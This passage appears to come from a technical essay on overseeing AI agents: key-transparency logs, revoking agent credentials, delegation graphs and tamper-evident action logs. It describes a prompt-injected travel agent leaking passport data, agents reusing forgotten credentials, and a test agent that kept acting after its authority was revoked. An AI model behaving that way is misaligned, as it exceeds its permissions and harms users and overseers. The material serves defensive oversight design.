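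Key transparency replaces most of these comparisons with a log of everyone's public keys. The operator can't publish the log as a plain list, because that would reveal who uses the service. McMillion and Linker (2026), in *Key Transparency Protocol*, a draft internet standard, hide each entry as follows:

1. The operator computes a position for the entry with a verifiable random function (VRF). This works like a hash function that needs a private key. The output looks random, but the operator can also produce a proof that lets anyone with the matching public key check it.
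2. The operator computes a commitment to the entry's contents. This is a hash of the contents together with a random salt. It reveals nothing about the contents until the operator discloses them and the salt, and the operator can't later claim that it stood for something else.
3. The operator stores the commitment at that position in a tree. Whenever the tree changes, the operator adds its new top hash and the time to a Merkle-tree log of the kind used for certificates.

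For Bob's third key, the calculations are

position = VRF(private key, Bob's number ‖ 3)

commitment = HMAC(K, salt ‖ Bob's number ‖ 3 ‖ Bob's public key)

leaf = Hash(0x02 ‖ position ‖ commitment),

where HMAC is a standard way of hashing data with a key, and K is a fixed value that everyone knows.

An ordinary hash would not hide Bob's number. There are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds. With a VRF, only the operator can calculate the positions.

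Each input also has only one valid position, so the operator can't store two versions of Bob's third key in different parts of the tree. The operator can prove that Bob has no fourth key by showing that its position is empty, which lets Alice's phone confirm that the third key is current.

Bob's phone regularly looks up Bob's entries. If it finds a fourth key that Bob never created, someone may be impersonating him. As Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, only the user knows whether they recently changed a key, so nobody else can do this check.

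An outside auditor only checks that the operator builds each new version of the tree correctly from the last. According to *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), the auditor sees positions and commitments but no names or keys. It still learns the number of changes, their order and roughly when each happened. The operator can add fake entries, which the auditor can't tell from real ones, to hide how many people join or change keys.

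### WhatsApp's directory

WhatsApp has run a system like this since 2023. Its owner, Meta (2023), reported billions of entries and tens of thousands of key changes a minute. The server could not keep up if it added each change separately, so it queues them and adds them in batches. According to a WhatsApp technical paper (2023), the server added a batch every five minutes. Each batch produces a new version of the directory, called an epoch.

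When Alice opens the encryption page for Bob, her phone requests proofs for Bob's key and her own. It usually shows one of three results within seconds:

- **Verified:** both keys match the directory.
- **Pending:** one of them changed so recently that WhatsApp has not added it yet. Alice should try again later.
- **Failed:** a key is missing or different. Alice and Bob should compare the 60-digit code themselves.

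WhatsApp publishes a proof for every epoch and keeps it in storage that prevents changes for at least five years. Anyone can check the proofs, and Cloudflare does so automatically. Meunier and Galicer describe two checks in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. Cloudflare first confirms that the epochs are consecutive and that it has seen only one version of each, then signs the epoch with a timestamp. It later runs a separate, slower check that WhatsApp changed the tree correctly.

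In the 2023 design, Alice's phone checked WhatsApp's own signature on the directory's top hash, but a dishonest WhatsApp could sign two different hashes. Cloudflare's signature would expose this only if someone compared the hash on Alice's phone with the one Cloudflare signed.

The app also could not yet request a history of the user's own keys. WhatsApp could therefore have added a false key for Bob, let Alice use it and then restored the real one. Bob's phone would have found the correct key at its next check, and only the history would have shown the false one. WhatsApp planned to add history checks later.

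Meta has since extended the approach to Messenger. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports a new epoch about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of new keys. There are so many because Messenger records a key for every device a user logs in on. At 200,000 keys per epoch, the directory would gain 144 million keys a day. Cloudflare audits this directory too.

### The common standard

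The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, is working on a common design for such directories. According to IETF meeting slides, the architecture document had passed its working group's last call for comments by March 2026. IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)*, the group's document list, then showed it waiting for the write-up that precedes wider review. McMillion revised the architecture document again in June. The protocol is less far along, and its November 2, 2026 version was still a working group draft.

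In slides for the March meeting, McMillion (2026) proposed testing the protocol in working software before asking the group for final approval. The slides list six published projects, three of them from the messaging service Signal. McMillion's own program, which was about 95% complete, could probably handle more than 1,000 key changes a second. Messenger, at 200,000 keys every two minutes, would need about 1,700 a second. A proof of someone's current key is 1.3 to 4.8 kilobytes.

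### When checks fail or reveal too much

Key transparency detects a false key only if Bob's phone comes back online and checks. A phone that has lost its saved data, perhaps because Bob reinstalled the app, may also fail to detect that an entry it once relied on has disappeared. McMillion therefore recommends that phones and auditors complete their checks in much less time than the usual interval between such losses.

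In some deployments, when Alice's phone receives a very new key for Bob, it checks later that the key is still in the log. If the operator shows Alice a false key and later removes it, either her phone will detect the removal or Bob's will already have detected the false key.

Users also have to trust the auditor. Meiklejohn and colleagues object that users can't verify that auditors are doing their checks. WhatsApp's public proofs reduce this problem because anyone can repeat Cloudflare's checks, though most users never will.

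Lookups can reveal who is talking to whom. A messaging company often knows this already, but an outside company that ran the directory would learn how often people looked up each user. Some services hide the sender's identity even from the operator, and a lookup by the recipient could reveal it. In McMillion's solution, the sender includes the proof of their key inside the encrypted message, so the recipient doesn't have to look it up.

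### Deleting data from an append-only log

Privacy laws often give people a right to have their data deleted, while an append-only log is supposed to keep everything. The usual answer is to put only the salted commitment in the log and keep the data and salt elsewhere. When Bob asks for deletion, the operator deletes both. The commitment stays, so the log's hashes still work, but the commitment no longer reveals Bob's key.

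The salt matters because the contents may be easy to guess. If an entry contained only the hash of "one ticket, Lisbon to Oslo, 365 euros", anyone could hash likely routes and prices and look for a match, even after the operator had deleted the original. With a random 128-bit salt, they would also have to guess the salt, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

Positions take longer to remove. The operator can delete Bob's positions from the current tree at once, but older trees still contain them, and the protocol needs those trees for a while. The architecture draft lets operators set a maximum lifetime for log entries, after which they can delete the old trees. According to McMillion's slides, this lifetime can't exceed the legal deadline for deletion. If the deadline were 45 days, the operator might be unable to prove which key a user had last year, even if that user never asked for deletion.

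Deletion weakens the log as evidence, because the log can then show only that an entry existed at a certain time, not what it contained. Anyone who saved the data and salt can still prove the contents, so deletion can favor whichever party kept better records. In a dispute over a flight an agent booked, for example, the airline might have saved both while the user saved neither.

WhatsApp replaces deleted entries with a fixed marker called a tombstone. A phone that encounters one has to accept the remaining hash without checking it against the original data, but it does check that every older entry for that account is also a tombstone. WhatsApp therefore can't delete one entry from the middle of Bob's history and leave the older ones in place. But if Bob deletes his account, WhatsApp erases the contents of all his entries, including any false key it had added.

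### What would work for agents' actions

A log of agents' actions could use the same commitments. Outsiders could then check that nobody had removed an entry, but they would not learn who flew where. The travel agent's user could open the entries about their own trip, and the airline could open those about its own sales.

The travel agent's user would have more trouble than Bob judging whether the entries were right. Bob knows whether he has a new phone, so he can recognize a false key. The user knows they wanted a ticket for less than 400 euros, but not which searches the agent should have run or what data each tool needed. Someone would have to decide whether those actions made sense.

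Missing entries are also a bigger problem for agents than for keys. If Alice's phone refuses any key that isn't in the directory, an attacker has to log a false key before using it. But an airline can sell a ticket whether or not anyone records the sale, unless the tool gateway blocks purchases that aren't in the log.

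## Revoking an AI agent's authority

If the travel agent starts buying tickets for a stranger, a log can show what it bought, but someone has to withdraw its authority to prevent the next purchase. Withdrawing that authority can be harder than revoking the bank's certificate because the agent may hold several credentials, may have passed some of its authority to other agents, and may work through several companies' gateways.

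### How an agent gets its authority

An agent usually has to establish both what it is and whom it acts for. Otsuka and colleagues call these its workload identity and its delegated identity. A SPIFFE certificate can establish the first and an OAuth token the second.

An extension of OAuth called token exchange combines the two:

1. The user signs in and approves the grant, and the authorization server issues a token for it.
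2. The agent sends this token back to the server along with its own workload credential.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token that names the user and the agent.
4. The agent presents the new token to the airline's gateway.

For the flight to Oslo, the new token might contain this information:

```
user:      customer-4821
agent:     travel-agent-17
valid at:  airline.example
allows:    buy one ticket, up to 400 euros
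expires:   14:05
```

Because the token names both the user and the agent, the issuer can cancel the agent's authority while the user stays logged in. If the user had given the agent a password instead, they would have to change it to revoke the agent's access, and every other program that used the password would lose access too.

NIST describes a similar problem with agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's account. Such an agent can do anything the employee can, and the company has trouble keeping a central record of it, so the security team may have no separate credential to revoke. NIST also warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Canceling the agent's original token would not revoke those credentials.

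### Whether existing standards are enough

In February, NIST asked industry how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. By August, it was arguing that agent protocols should build on standards that companies already use, including OAuth and SPIFFE. It also pointed to newer work such as Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of a grant along a chain of calls so that authority shrinks as one agent passes it to the next. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) added design principles to NIST's series.

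*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, is more specific about the limits of existing tools. OAuth works well when the agent and its tools belong to one trust domain, such as a company, and the user is present while the agent works. It may fall short when an agent deals with other companies, works unattended for a long time or serves several people with different permissions. South wants agents to stop impersonating users and to use credentials that operators can revoke promptly.

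Two of the problems South describes would get in the way of prompt revocation. Both involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools:

- MCP servers could let any program register and receive credentials without identifying itself. An operator who cut off a misbehaving agent might find that it simply registered again, much as a web attacker could go to another CA for a new certificate.
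- An MCP server often has to log in to another service, such as Salesforce, to do what the agent asks. The protocol has not fully standardized that second login. Canceling the agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel it, so a job that has already started might continue.

An earlier proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), focuses on letting a service such as the airline verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person allowed the action. The credential builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, and could be linked to an ordinary email account. An assistant would have separate credentials for work and personal tasks, so an employer could revoke the work credential without affecting the personal one.

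Otsuka and colleagues are less hopeful. They rated only one of the standards they reviewed, workload identity, as ready for production, and they argue that agent identity needs a new design instead of an extension of systems made for people. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that the identity systems organizations have built do not match what people and agents expect of them.

South's distinction seems the most useful for revocation. A company that runs the agent, the authorization server and the gateways can do a good deal with existing standards. Revocation is harder when the airline's gateway has to act on a decision made elsewhere.

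### How the news reaches a gateway

OAuth has had a standard revocation request since 2013. An agent's software can send this request to the authorization server when it no longer needs a token, and the server then cancels the token. But a gateway that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting it until it expires. Under the standard, a cancellation may also reach some servers later than others.

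A gateway can check the token with the issuer before every call, which brings back the choice between soft-fail and hard-fail. It can also download a status list. In the version that the web standards body W3C published in 2025, the issuer assigns each credential a position in a row of bits and changes that bit when it revokes the credential. A list for a million tokens takes 1,000,000 / 8 = 125,000 bytes before compression, so downloading it takes little bandwidth, but the gateway will miss any revocation made since its last download.

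The third method is to send notice of a revocation as soon as it happens. The Shared Signals Framework is a specification for passing security events between organizations, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events, such as "session revoked". The issuer's server signs an event and either pushes it to a receiver or holds it until the receiver requests it. The receiver checks the signature, acknowledges the event and passes it on to the gateways it serves.

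Keycloak, an open-source login server, includes an experimental version of this system. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested it with one receiver that got pushed events and one that had to check for them. The first receiver's gateway refused the agent's calls after the push. The second receiver's gateway kept accepting them until the receiver checked for events, so the delay there would depend mostly on how often it checks. The paper reports whether events arrived, but not how long delivery took.

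Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest a simple way to budget for such delays. If an agent makes v calls a second, a gateway may rely on a stored approval for T seconds, and the news takes d seconds to arrive, then the number of calls that could slip through is

v × (T + d).

If an agent makes one call a second, approvals are stored for 60 seconds, and a revocation takes 10 seconds to deliver, the agent can make 70 calls after its authority is revoked. Faster delivery would help little here, since even instant delivery would still allow 60 calls.

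Some proposals aim for much shorter delays. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global index of AI agents with revocation in less than a second. Agents would carry credentials that last under five minutes, and issuers would also publish status lists. Short lifetimes alone can't make revocation that fast, because a five-minute credential can remain usable for minutes after it is revoked. Gateways would have to fetch a new status list every second or reliably receive revocation events pushed to them.

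### When a revocation is complete

Liu, Yu and Zhang ask when an issuer can truthfully say that a revocation is finished. They divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1, queued | The issuer's server has saved a signed event for sending |
| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has replied that it got the event |
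| C3, persisted | The receiver has checked the event and stored it |
| C4, gateway enforced | Every gateway has saved an instruction to refuse the agent and has sent a receipt |
| C5, effect prevented | None of the calls that the revocation should stop has had an effect during a stated period |

The revocation is complete if C0 holds and every gateway has reached both C4 and C5. Stages C1 to C3 show progress but aren't part of the test.

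Two revocations can have identical issuer and receiver records up to C3 and still end differently. In one, every gateway gets the instruction and refuses the agent. In the other, a receiver can't reach one of its gateways, which still has the old approval and lets a purchase through. Anyone who sees only those records has to give the same answer in both cases, so they will either call the second revocation complete when it isn't or fail to recognize that the first one is. More careful record-keeping by the issuer and receivers can't fix this, because the difference lies in what happened at the gateway.

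The argument holds unless the issuer has more information or makes more assumptions. If every gateway refuses calls after a minute without hearing from its receiver, the issuer can wait that long. It can also wait for the agent's tokens to expire. Otherwise, it needs evidence from the gateways.

Receipts from every gateway aren't enough to establish C5, because a gateway could confirm the instruction and then fail to apply it. The evidence has to come from another source, such as the airline's sales records in the travel agent's case. C5 also covers only the gateways, calls and period that someone listed in advance, so a gateway missing from that list could still be selling tickets.

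### The 16-machine test

Liu, Yu and Zhang rented 16 machines from Amazon's cloud service to measure the gap between storing a revocation and enforcing it. Eight were gateways. The other eight ran Keycloak and its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, the program that made the calls, and a controller that caused faults. Receiver A served four of the gateways and receiver B served the other four.

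In each round, the researchers created a real Keycloak session, logged it out to trigger a revocation, then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Any call that got through would create a file or add a row to a database. They counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' own reports.

They ran the test under three conditions:

- **Normal delivery.** Both receivers stored the event and passed it on. The gateways refused all 225 calls.
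- **Blocked delivery.** A firewall rule stopped receiver B from sending instructions to its gateways. B still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways accepted all 112 calls that came to them, and all 112 took effect.
- **Recovery.** The researchers removed the rule, B's gateways got the instruction, and all 225 calls failed again.

They did this 30 times and then repeated the whole experiment on a newly built set of machines. The counts were identical in every round. With delivery blocked, 112 calls got through per round, for a total of 3,360 in each experiment.

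The test shows that an issuer's records can look perfect while half of its gateways ignore the revocation. The share of calls that got through, 112 of 225 or 49.78%, does not measure how often revocations fail in practice, because the researchers imposed the fault and decided beforehand that receiver B's gateways would handle 112 of the calls. If B had served two gateways instead of four, the share would have been about a quarter.

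Receiver B could not have recovered the event by asking Keycloak for any events it had missed, because B had already acknowledged this one and it was no longer pending in Keycloak. A repair system would need to react to missing receipts from gateways or read revocations from an independent source.

The researchers found the same gap with Open Policy Agent, a separately developed program for making access decisions. In a smaller test on one machine, they cut off updates to the copy that handled file calls, and again all 112 of those calls took effect.

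### The live-agent test

The calls in that test came from a fixed list, whereas a real agent reacts to what happens. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore ran the unmodified agent from MCPMark, a public set of tasks for agents that use MCP tools. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. They chose ten tasks involving files or databases and ran each twice under each condition. In one condition, they revoked nothing. In the others, they revoked the agent's authority after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result.

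| | Normal delivery | Blocked delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls that gateways allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

When the gateways refused its calls, the agent soon gave up. In runs with any further calls, it made about 1.8 per run, compared with 19 when the calls worked. The totals of 31 and 344 calls are therefore partly results of the revocation and shouldn't be treated as two samples of the same behavior. Not every successful call mattered, since many probably only read data.

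The agent completed its task in only 4 of the 60 runs, including runs without a revocation. A more capable agent might do less damage by accident, or it might persist longer after a refusal and look for a way around it. The experiment shows that an agent will keep using authority it should have lost, but not how much harm a typical agent would do.

### What it costs to be sure

Liu, Yu and Zhang also built a monitor that collects gateway receipts and records of what took effect, then reports whether the revocation is complete. They tested it on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating a stored event (C3) as success produced seven false reports of completion, relying on gateway receipts (C4) produced five, and the monitor produced none. Because the researchers designed both the monitor and the cases, the test checks whether the monitor works as intended but is not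 an independent trial. With 1,024 gateways, saving all the receipts took 3.8 seconds because the program wrote them to disk one at a time.

To look for a fix, the researchers compared ten ways of spreading revocations in a simulation with 1,000 gateways, some of which never received the ordinary notice. The most promising method pushed events to gateways, let them pass missing events to one another, and kept a readable log as a backup. The researchers had set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway in advance.

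| Gateways cut off | Method | Calls wrongly accepted per gateway | Messages per gateway | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.88 | 8.0 | Yes |
| 20% | Reading a log every 10 seconds | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.66 | 9.5 | No |
| 50% | Reading a log every 10 seconds | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |

At 20%, repair cut the number of wrongly accepted calls by 98%. At 50%, it still worked well but exceeded the message limit. The researchers report this as a failure, and they were right not to change the limit afterwards. Still, a company choosing between the two methods might gladly accept three or four extra short messages to avoid about 49 unauthorized calls, so the failure is weak evidence against using repair.

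The simulation also tested asking the issuer before every call, which took 600 messages per gateway. When 20% of the gateways were cut off, hard-fail made them refuse a fifth of the legitimate work. The researchers also tried setting priorities by risk, hoping to reduce harm by at least 30% on MCPMark tasks, but the results were slightly worse than treating everything equally.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

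The travel agent might use a booking agent, which might use a payment agent. If the travel agent loses its authority, someone has to work out which of the others should lose theirs too. Liu, Yu and Jiang treat this as a graph problem, where each agent is a point and each delegation is an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it.

Suppose a company has set up these agents:

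```
               company
              /       \
   trip planner       event planner
              \       /
            booking agent
                  |
            payment agent
```

An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of delegations leads to it from the company. Write reach(G) for the set of agents with such a chain in the graph G. If the company withdraws delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are

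T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

where the backslash means "except for those in". In words, they are the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal and aren't afterwards.

Suppose the company no longer wants the trip planner to use the booking agent, so it removes the arrow between them. All four agents are still reachable, because the event planner also delegates to the booking agent. T(e) is therefore empty, and no agent should lose authority. A common simpler rule revokes the booking agent and everything below it. The event planner could then no longer buy tickets, although nobody had objected to its work.

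The opposite mistake can happen between companies. If there were no event planner and the payment agent belonged to the airline, removing the same arrow would cut the only chain to both the booking agent and the payment agent, so T(e) would contain both. If the company could revoke only the agents it runs, it would stop the booking agent but miss the payment agent, which might still be working on an earlier request.

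In the third case, the graph is again complete, and the company wants neither planner to use the booking agent. T(e) is empty for each arrow by itself, because the other arrow still provides a chain, but removing both arrows makes the booking and payment agents unreachable. Software that applies the formula to each arrow in the original graph and then combines the answers will therefore revoke no agents, even though the formula is right. It can avoid this by updating the graph after the first withdrawal or by calculating the two together. In 39,991 tests on random graphs, combining separate answers missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

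The formula works for only one kind of request, and only if either planner's approval is enough. If the company required both planners to approve, removing one arrow should disable the booking agent. If someone has stolen the booking agent's key, the company should revoke the agent itself, no matter how many others still want to use it.

### The LangGraph results

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested these rules on workflows built with LangGraph, a popular framework for combining agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, more than one agent delegated to the same agent, and in 8 the sharing crossed between organizations. They then simulated withdrawing each delegation, a total of 1,960 withdrawals.

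| Rule | Withdrawals with the right result |
|---|---|
| Revoke agents that no chain reaches | 100% |
| Revoke the agent and everything below it | 35.7% |
| Revoke only within one's own organization | 49.0% |

The first rule's perfect score follows from how a right result was defined, so only the other two rules' scores are informative. Revoking everything below an agent disabled the shared agent in all 320 cases where another agent still had a valid claim on it. Revoking only within one organization missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the effects should have crossed an organizational boundary.

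These percentages are less precise than 1,960 trials would suggest, because the 20 repetitions were nearly the same. If the 25 combinations are treated as the sample, the "everything below it" rule revoked too much for an average of 47% of delegations, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 65%. The researchers also designed the workflows themselves, but of 47 workflow graphs they took from other people's published LangGraph programs, 31 had a component with more than one parent. Sharing looks common, although those graphs show how programs pass control, which may differ from who granted authority to whom.

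The airline also needs to check the answer without trusting the company. In the researchers' design, each delegation carries a signature. The company sends a working chain of delegations for every agent that keeps its authority, and the organization behind each revoked agent signs a complete list of the delegations that agent had accepted. The company then can't leave out the event planner's delegation to make it look as if the booking agent has lost its authority. The prototype rejected all 260 attempts to leave out a delegation in this way and all 500 revocations signed by someone without the right to make them.

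Checking a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second, which is acceptable because a gateway does it only when a revocation arrives, not at every call. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle, because the proofs were about two-thirds the size of the full graph and would still reveal a lot to the airline about how the company's agents work together. The design also needs a signed list of every agent with authority, and the participants have to agree beforehand on whose signatures to accept, which is harder between companies than inside one.

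### Who could refuse an agent

A browser vendor can block one certificate or stop trusting a whole CA, as Google did with Symantec. Several kinds of company could refuse agents in a similar way, but each would miss something:

| Candidate | What it could refuse | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity providers | New tokens for their customers' agents | Agents with credentials from elsewhere |
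| Tool gateways | Any call that passes through them | Actions by another route, such as a logged-in browser window |
| Payment networks | Charges to an account | Anything that costs nothing, such as deleting files |
| Model developers | Further use of a model they host | Agents that run on copies of a model elsewhere |

Anthony (2026) reports in *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security* that the login company Okta has formed an alliance with Amazon's cloud business and the security company CrowdStrike to combine identity signals with controls on running agents. One company's warning could then lead another to cut off an agent. But identity providers issue many of the credentials that agents use. A provider judging whether its own customers' agents were trustworthy would be in the same position as a CA running its own root program.

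The airline's gateway looks most like a browser, because it decides whether to accept a credential each time. But it lacks leverage, since an issuer of agent tokens could probably manage without one airline. The companies that write gateway software might have more influence if thousands of businesses used the same product and kept its default list of approved issuers, as most web users do with their browser's list of CAs.

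Payment networks could stop a purchase even if every gateway missed the revocation. South and colleagues recommend that an agent buy flights through a service that stores the card securely and enforces a spending limit, instead of receiving the card number in its instructions. The limit works even if nobody notices that the agent has gone wrong. But it covers only spending, and much of the work companies want agents to do doesn't involve buying things.

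Model developers could suspend a customer whose agents misbehave, which would stop every agent that depended on that account. But they would be poor judges of ordinary revocations because they don't know whether a user's grant has ended. And as Otsuka and colleagues note, anyone with a copy of a model can run as many instances as they like.

It is also unclear whose credentials any of these companies would accept. No issuer of agent identities is nearly as widely accepted as the large CAs. Raskar and colleagues don't expect one to appear, and propose separate zones of trust, each with its own issuers, which could vouch for one another. Even a single government may lack a common system. In August, Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, said that US agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI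 Agents* (2026).

Agents may not need new issuers to show whom they act for or whether that permission has been withdrawn. People already sign in to many websites with an account from a single large company, and the proposal by South and colleagues would attach agents to such accounts. The airline could then see whose agent it was dealing with, and the account's provider could announce that the user had withdrawn the grant. But the airline still wouldn't know whether the agent's software was sound, and the user may find out about a fault later than anyone else.

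Closed marketplaces seem a more likely place to start than the open internet. Reid and colleagues describe a middle ground between one company's own agents and agents that meet as strangers, where several organizations accept a common set of rules. A travel marketplace, for example, could require every participant to send receipts from its gateways when an agent loses its authority, and expel those that didn't. Airlines and travel agencies would want to stay in, so the threat of expulsion would give them a reason to comply.

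### What revocation cannot undo

Even if a revocation reached every gateway immediately, it would not undo the agent's earlier actions. If the agent had already emailed the user's passport number to a stranger, the stranger would still have it. A helper agent may also have received data or instructions that it can use without going through a gateway again.

Liu, Yu and Zhang suggest that systems handling high-impact work pause new calls until the gateways' receipts arrive, check each call with the issuer, or end the affected parts of the task. These measures can only prevent further actions. The airline or bank could also wait before carrying out actions that nobody can reverse. If a revocation normally takes a minute to reach every gateway, holding a large transfer for two minutes would give the revocation time to arrive. The delay would inconvenience a customer buying the last seat on a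 flight, so it makes sense mainly for expensive or permanent actions. It also helps only if somebody notices the problem before the two minutes are up.

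## Append-only logs of agent actions

People usually need a record of an agent's actions to notice that it is misbehaving. Ordinary software logs can provide one, but Sahu (2026) points out in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* that the operator whose conduct is in question writes those logs and can edit them. A customer or a court then has to take the operator's word. Several proposals try to fix this with the tools that certificate logs use.

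### Five tool calls

Suppose the travel agent makes five calls:

1. It searches for flights from Lisbon to Oslo.
2. It checks the baggage rules.
3. It buys a ticket for 365 euros.
4. It emails the itinerary to the user.
5. It emails the user's passport details to a stranger, because a malicious web page tricked it.

The company that runs the agent also runs the gateway and would rather the user never learned about call 5.

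In the simplest design, the gateway writes a short receipt for each call and signs it separately. If someone without the signing key changes 365 euros to 265, the signature becomes invalid. But the receipts aren't linked to each other, so the company can hand over four and withhold the fifth.

Sahu's receipts form a hash chain. Each one takes up a line in a file and includes the hash of the line before it:

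line 4 = record 4, SHA-256(line 3), signature

line 5 = record 5, SHA-256(line 4), signature

The signature covers both the record and the hash. If someone deletes line 3, the hash in line 4 no longer matches the preceding line, which is now line 2. Inserting or reordering lines breaks the chain in the same way.

Deleting line 5 leaves a valid chain of four lines, because no later line contains its hash. The company can also alter line 3 if it has the signing key, which it probably does if it owns the gateway. It only has to recalculate the hashes in lines 4 and 5 and sign lines 3, 4 and 5 again.

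A Merkle log with outside witnesses prevents both tricks. Once the witnesses have signed the top hash of a tree that holds all five records, the company can't rewrite them with its own key alone. A reader who gets the latest top hash from the witnesses will also see that the log should have five entries.

| What happens | Separate receipts | Hash chain | Merkle log with witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
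| Someone without the key alters record 3 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone without the key deletes record 3 | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The company alters record 3 and signs again | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The company deletes record 5 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The gateway never records call 5 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last column assumes that the witnesses signed the log before the company tampered with it. If the company contacts them once an hour, an agent that makes one call a second can produce 3,600 records that the company can still change.

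Hash chains can also have outside witnesses. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that keeps a hash chain of an agent's actions. An outside witness periodically saves the number of records and the latest hash, which is enough to reveal that the fifth record is missing. Kuan hopes to fund the project by selling a witness service, so he has a financial interest in the argument, but Sahu makes the same point.

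The tree's main advantage over a witnessed chain is its short proofs. To check a record in the middle of a chain of 10 billion against the latest hash, a reader would need the 5 billion lines after it, or 2.5 terabytes at 500 bytes a line. An inclusion proof in the tree takes 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes. A chain also allows only one writer, since two gateways adding lines at once would create a fork. A witnessed chain is enough for the five calls above. A company with hundreds of gateways could keep one chain for each and put the latest hashes into a single tree.

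### Records that nobody wrote

None of the three designs detects a call that the gateway never recorded, because hashes and signatures protect only the data they were computed over. As Sahu writes, "Actions that were never recorded leave no trace." A log without call 5 looks the same as the log of an agent that stopped after call 4.

Certificate Transparency mostly avoids the problem of missing log entries because many browsers reject unlogged certificates. But if an agent emails someone's passport details to a stranger, the stranger can read them whether or not anyone logged the email.

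It helps if the agent doesn't keep its own records. In Sahu's design, an enforcement point beside the agent, such as a gateway, signs each record, so a web page that tricks the agent can't also keep the action out of the log. Halo-record runs inside the agent but can also import records from gateways. Neither arrangement stops the company from changing its gateway's settings or covers an agent that finds a way around the gateway.

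*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format in which the gateway or other recorder states whether it wrote each record before, during or after the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the format would require a record before any action that changes something outside the agent. Sharif argues that a record written afterwards can't show that a policy check took place in time. But the recorder supplies the label itself, so a dishonest recorder could write a record after the action and label it "before".

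In a stronger version, the gateway would have to get proof of logging from an outside log before each call, and the email provider or airline would refuse calls without that proof. An unlogged call would then fail, much as an unlogged certificate does. This would add some delay. Valsorda's keyserver collects witness signatures in less than a second, which is fine for buying a ticket, but an agent that made 1,000 calls a day and waited a full second before each would lose almost 17 minutes. Services would also have to cooperate, and an email provider has little reason to turn away messages because a stranger's log is incomplete.

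Sequence numbers are an easier way to detect missing records. The gateway numbers each call in a session and sends the number with it. If the email provider received call 5 and the company's log ends at call 4, a record is missing. Numbers that only the gateway sees are much less useful, because it can leave a call out of the log and give its number to the next one. Sharif's format also has a record that closes each session, so a file without one may have lost its end. However, a crash would also leave the file without a closing record, and a company with the signing key could write a new one.

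The most promising remedy is to compare records from both sides. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, would have the user's software, the agent and the outside service each produce their own records. A shared identifier travels with the calls so that an auditor can match the records later. Let A be the calls in the company's log and S the calls in the services' records. Then

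S \ A = calls missing from the company's log

A \ S = calls that no service confirms.

In the example, S \ A contains call 5. Calls in A \ S are harder to interpret, because a call may have failed before reaching the service, or the service may not keep records. A purchase the agent made through an ordinary browser window might have no identifier, so the auditor would have to match it by account, time and amount.

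Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that matching doesn't work if the service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes. It also can't cover actions that involve no outside service, such as an agent deleting a file on the company's own computer. It works best for payments, bookings and messages, where someone else has their own reasons to keep good records.

### What the IETF has adopted

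Much of this work is in Internet-Drafts, the IETF's working documents. An individual can submit one without IETF endorsement, and each version expires after six months. If a working group adopts a draft, the group takes over its development and the IETF may eventually publish it as an RFC, though only some RFCs are standards. The agent-logging drafts below are all individual submissions, although Sharif's draft lists "Standards Track" as its intended status.

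The most mature piece is SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Sahu cites its architecture as RFC 9943. SCITT is a general way to log signed statements, and an agent's records could use it as follows:

1. The gateway signs a statement, such as a record of the 365-euro purchase.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks it against the service's rules for what it accepts.
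3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof.
4. The gateway keeps the statement and receipt together, so that an auditor can later verify both.

A SCITT receipt proves that a statement is in a log, whereas Sahu's "receipts" are records of the actions themselves. SCITT doesn't specify what an agent's record should contain, so Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four kinds of record, covering conversations with users, actions, delegations and changes in permission.

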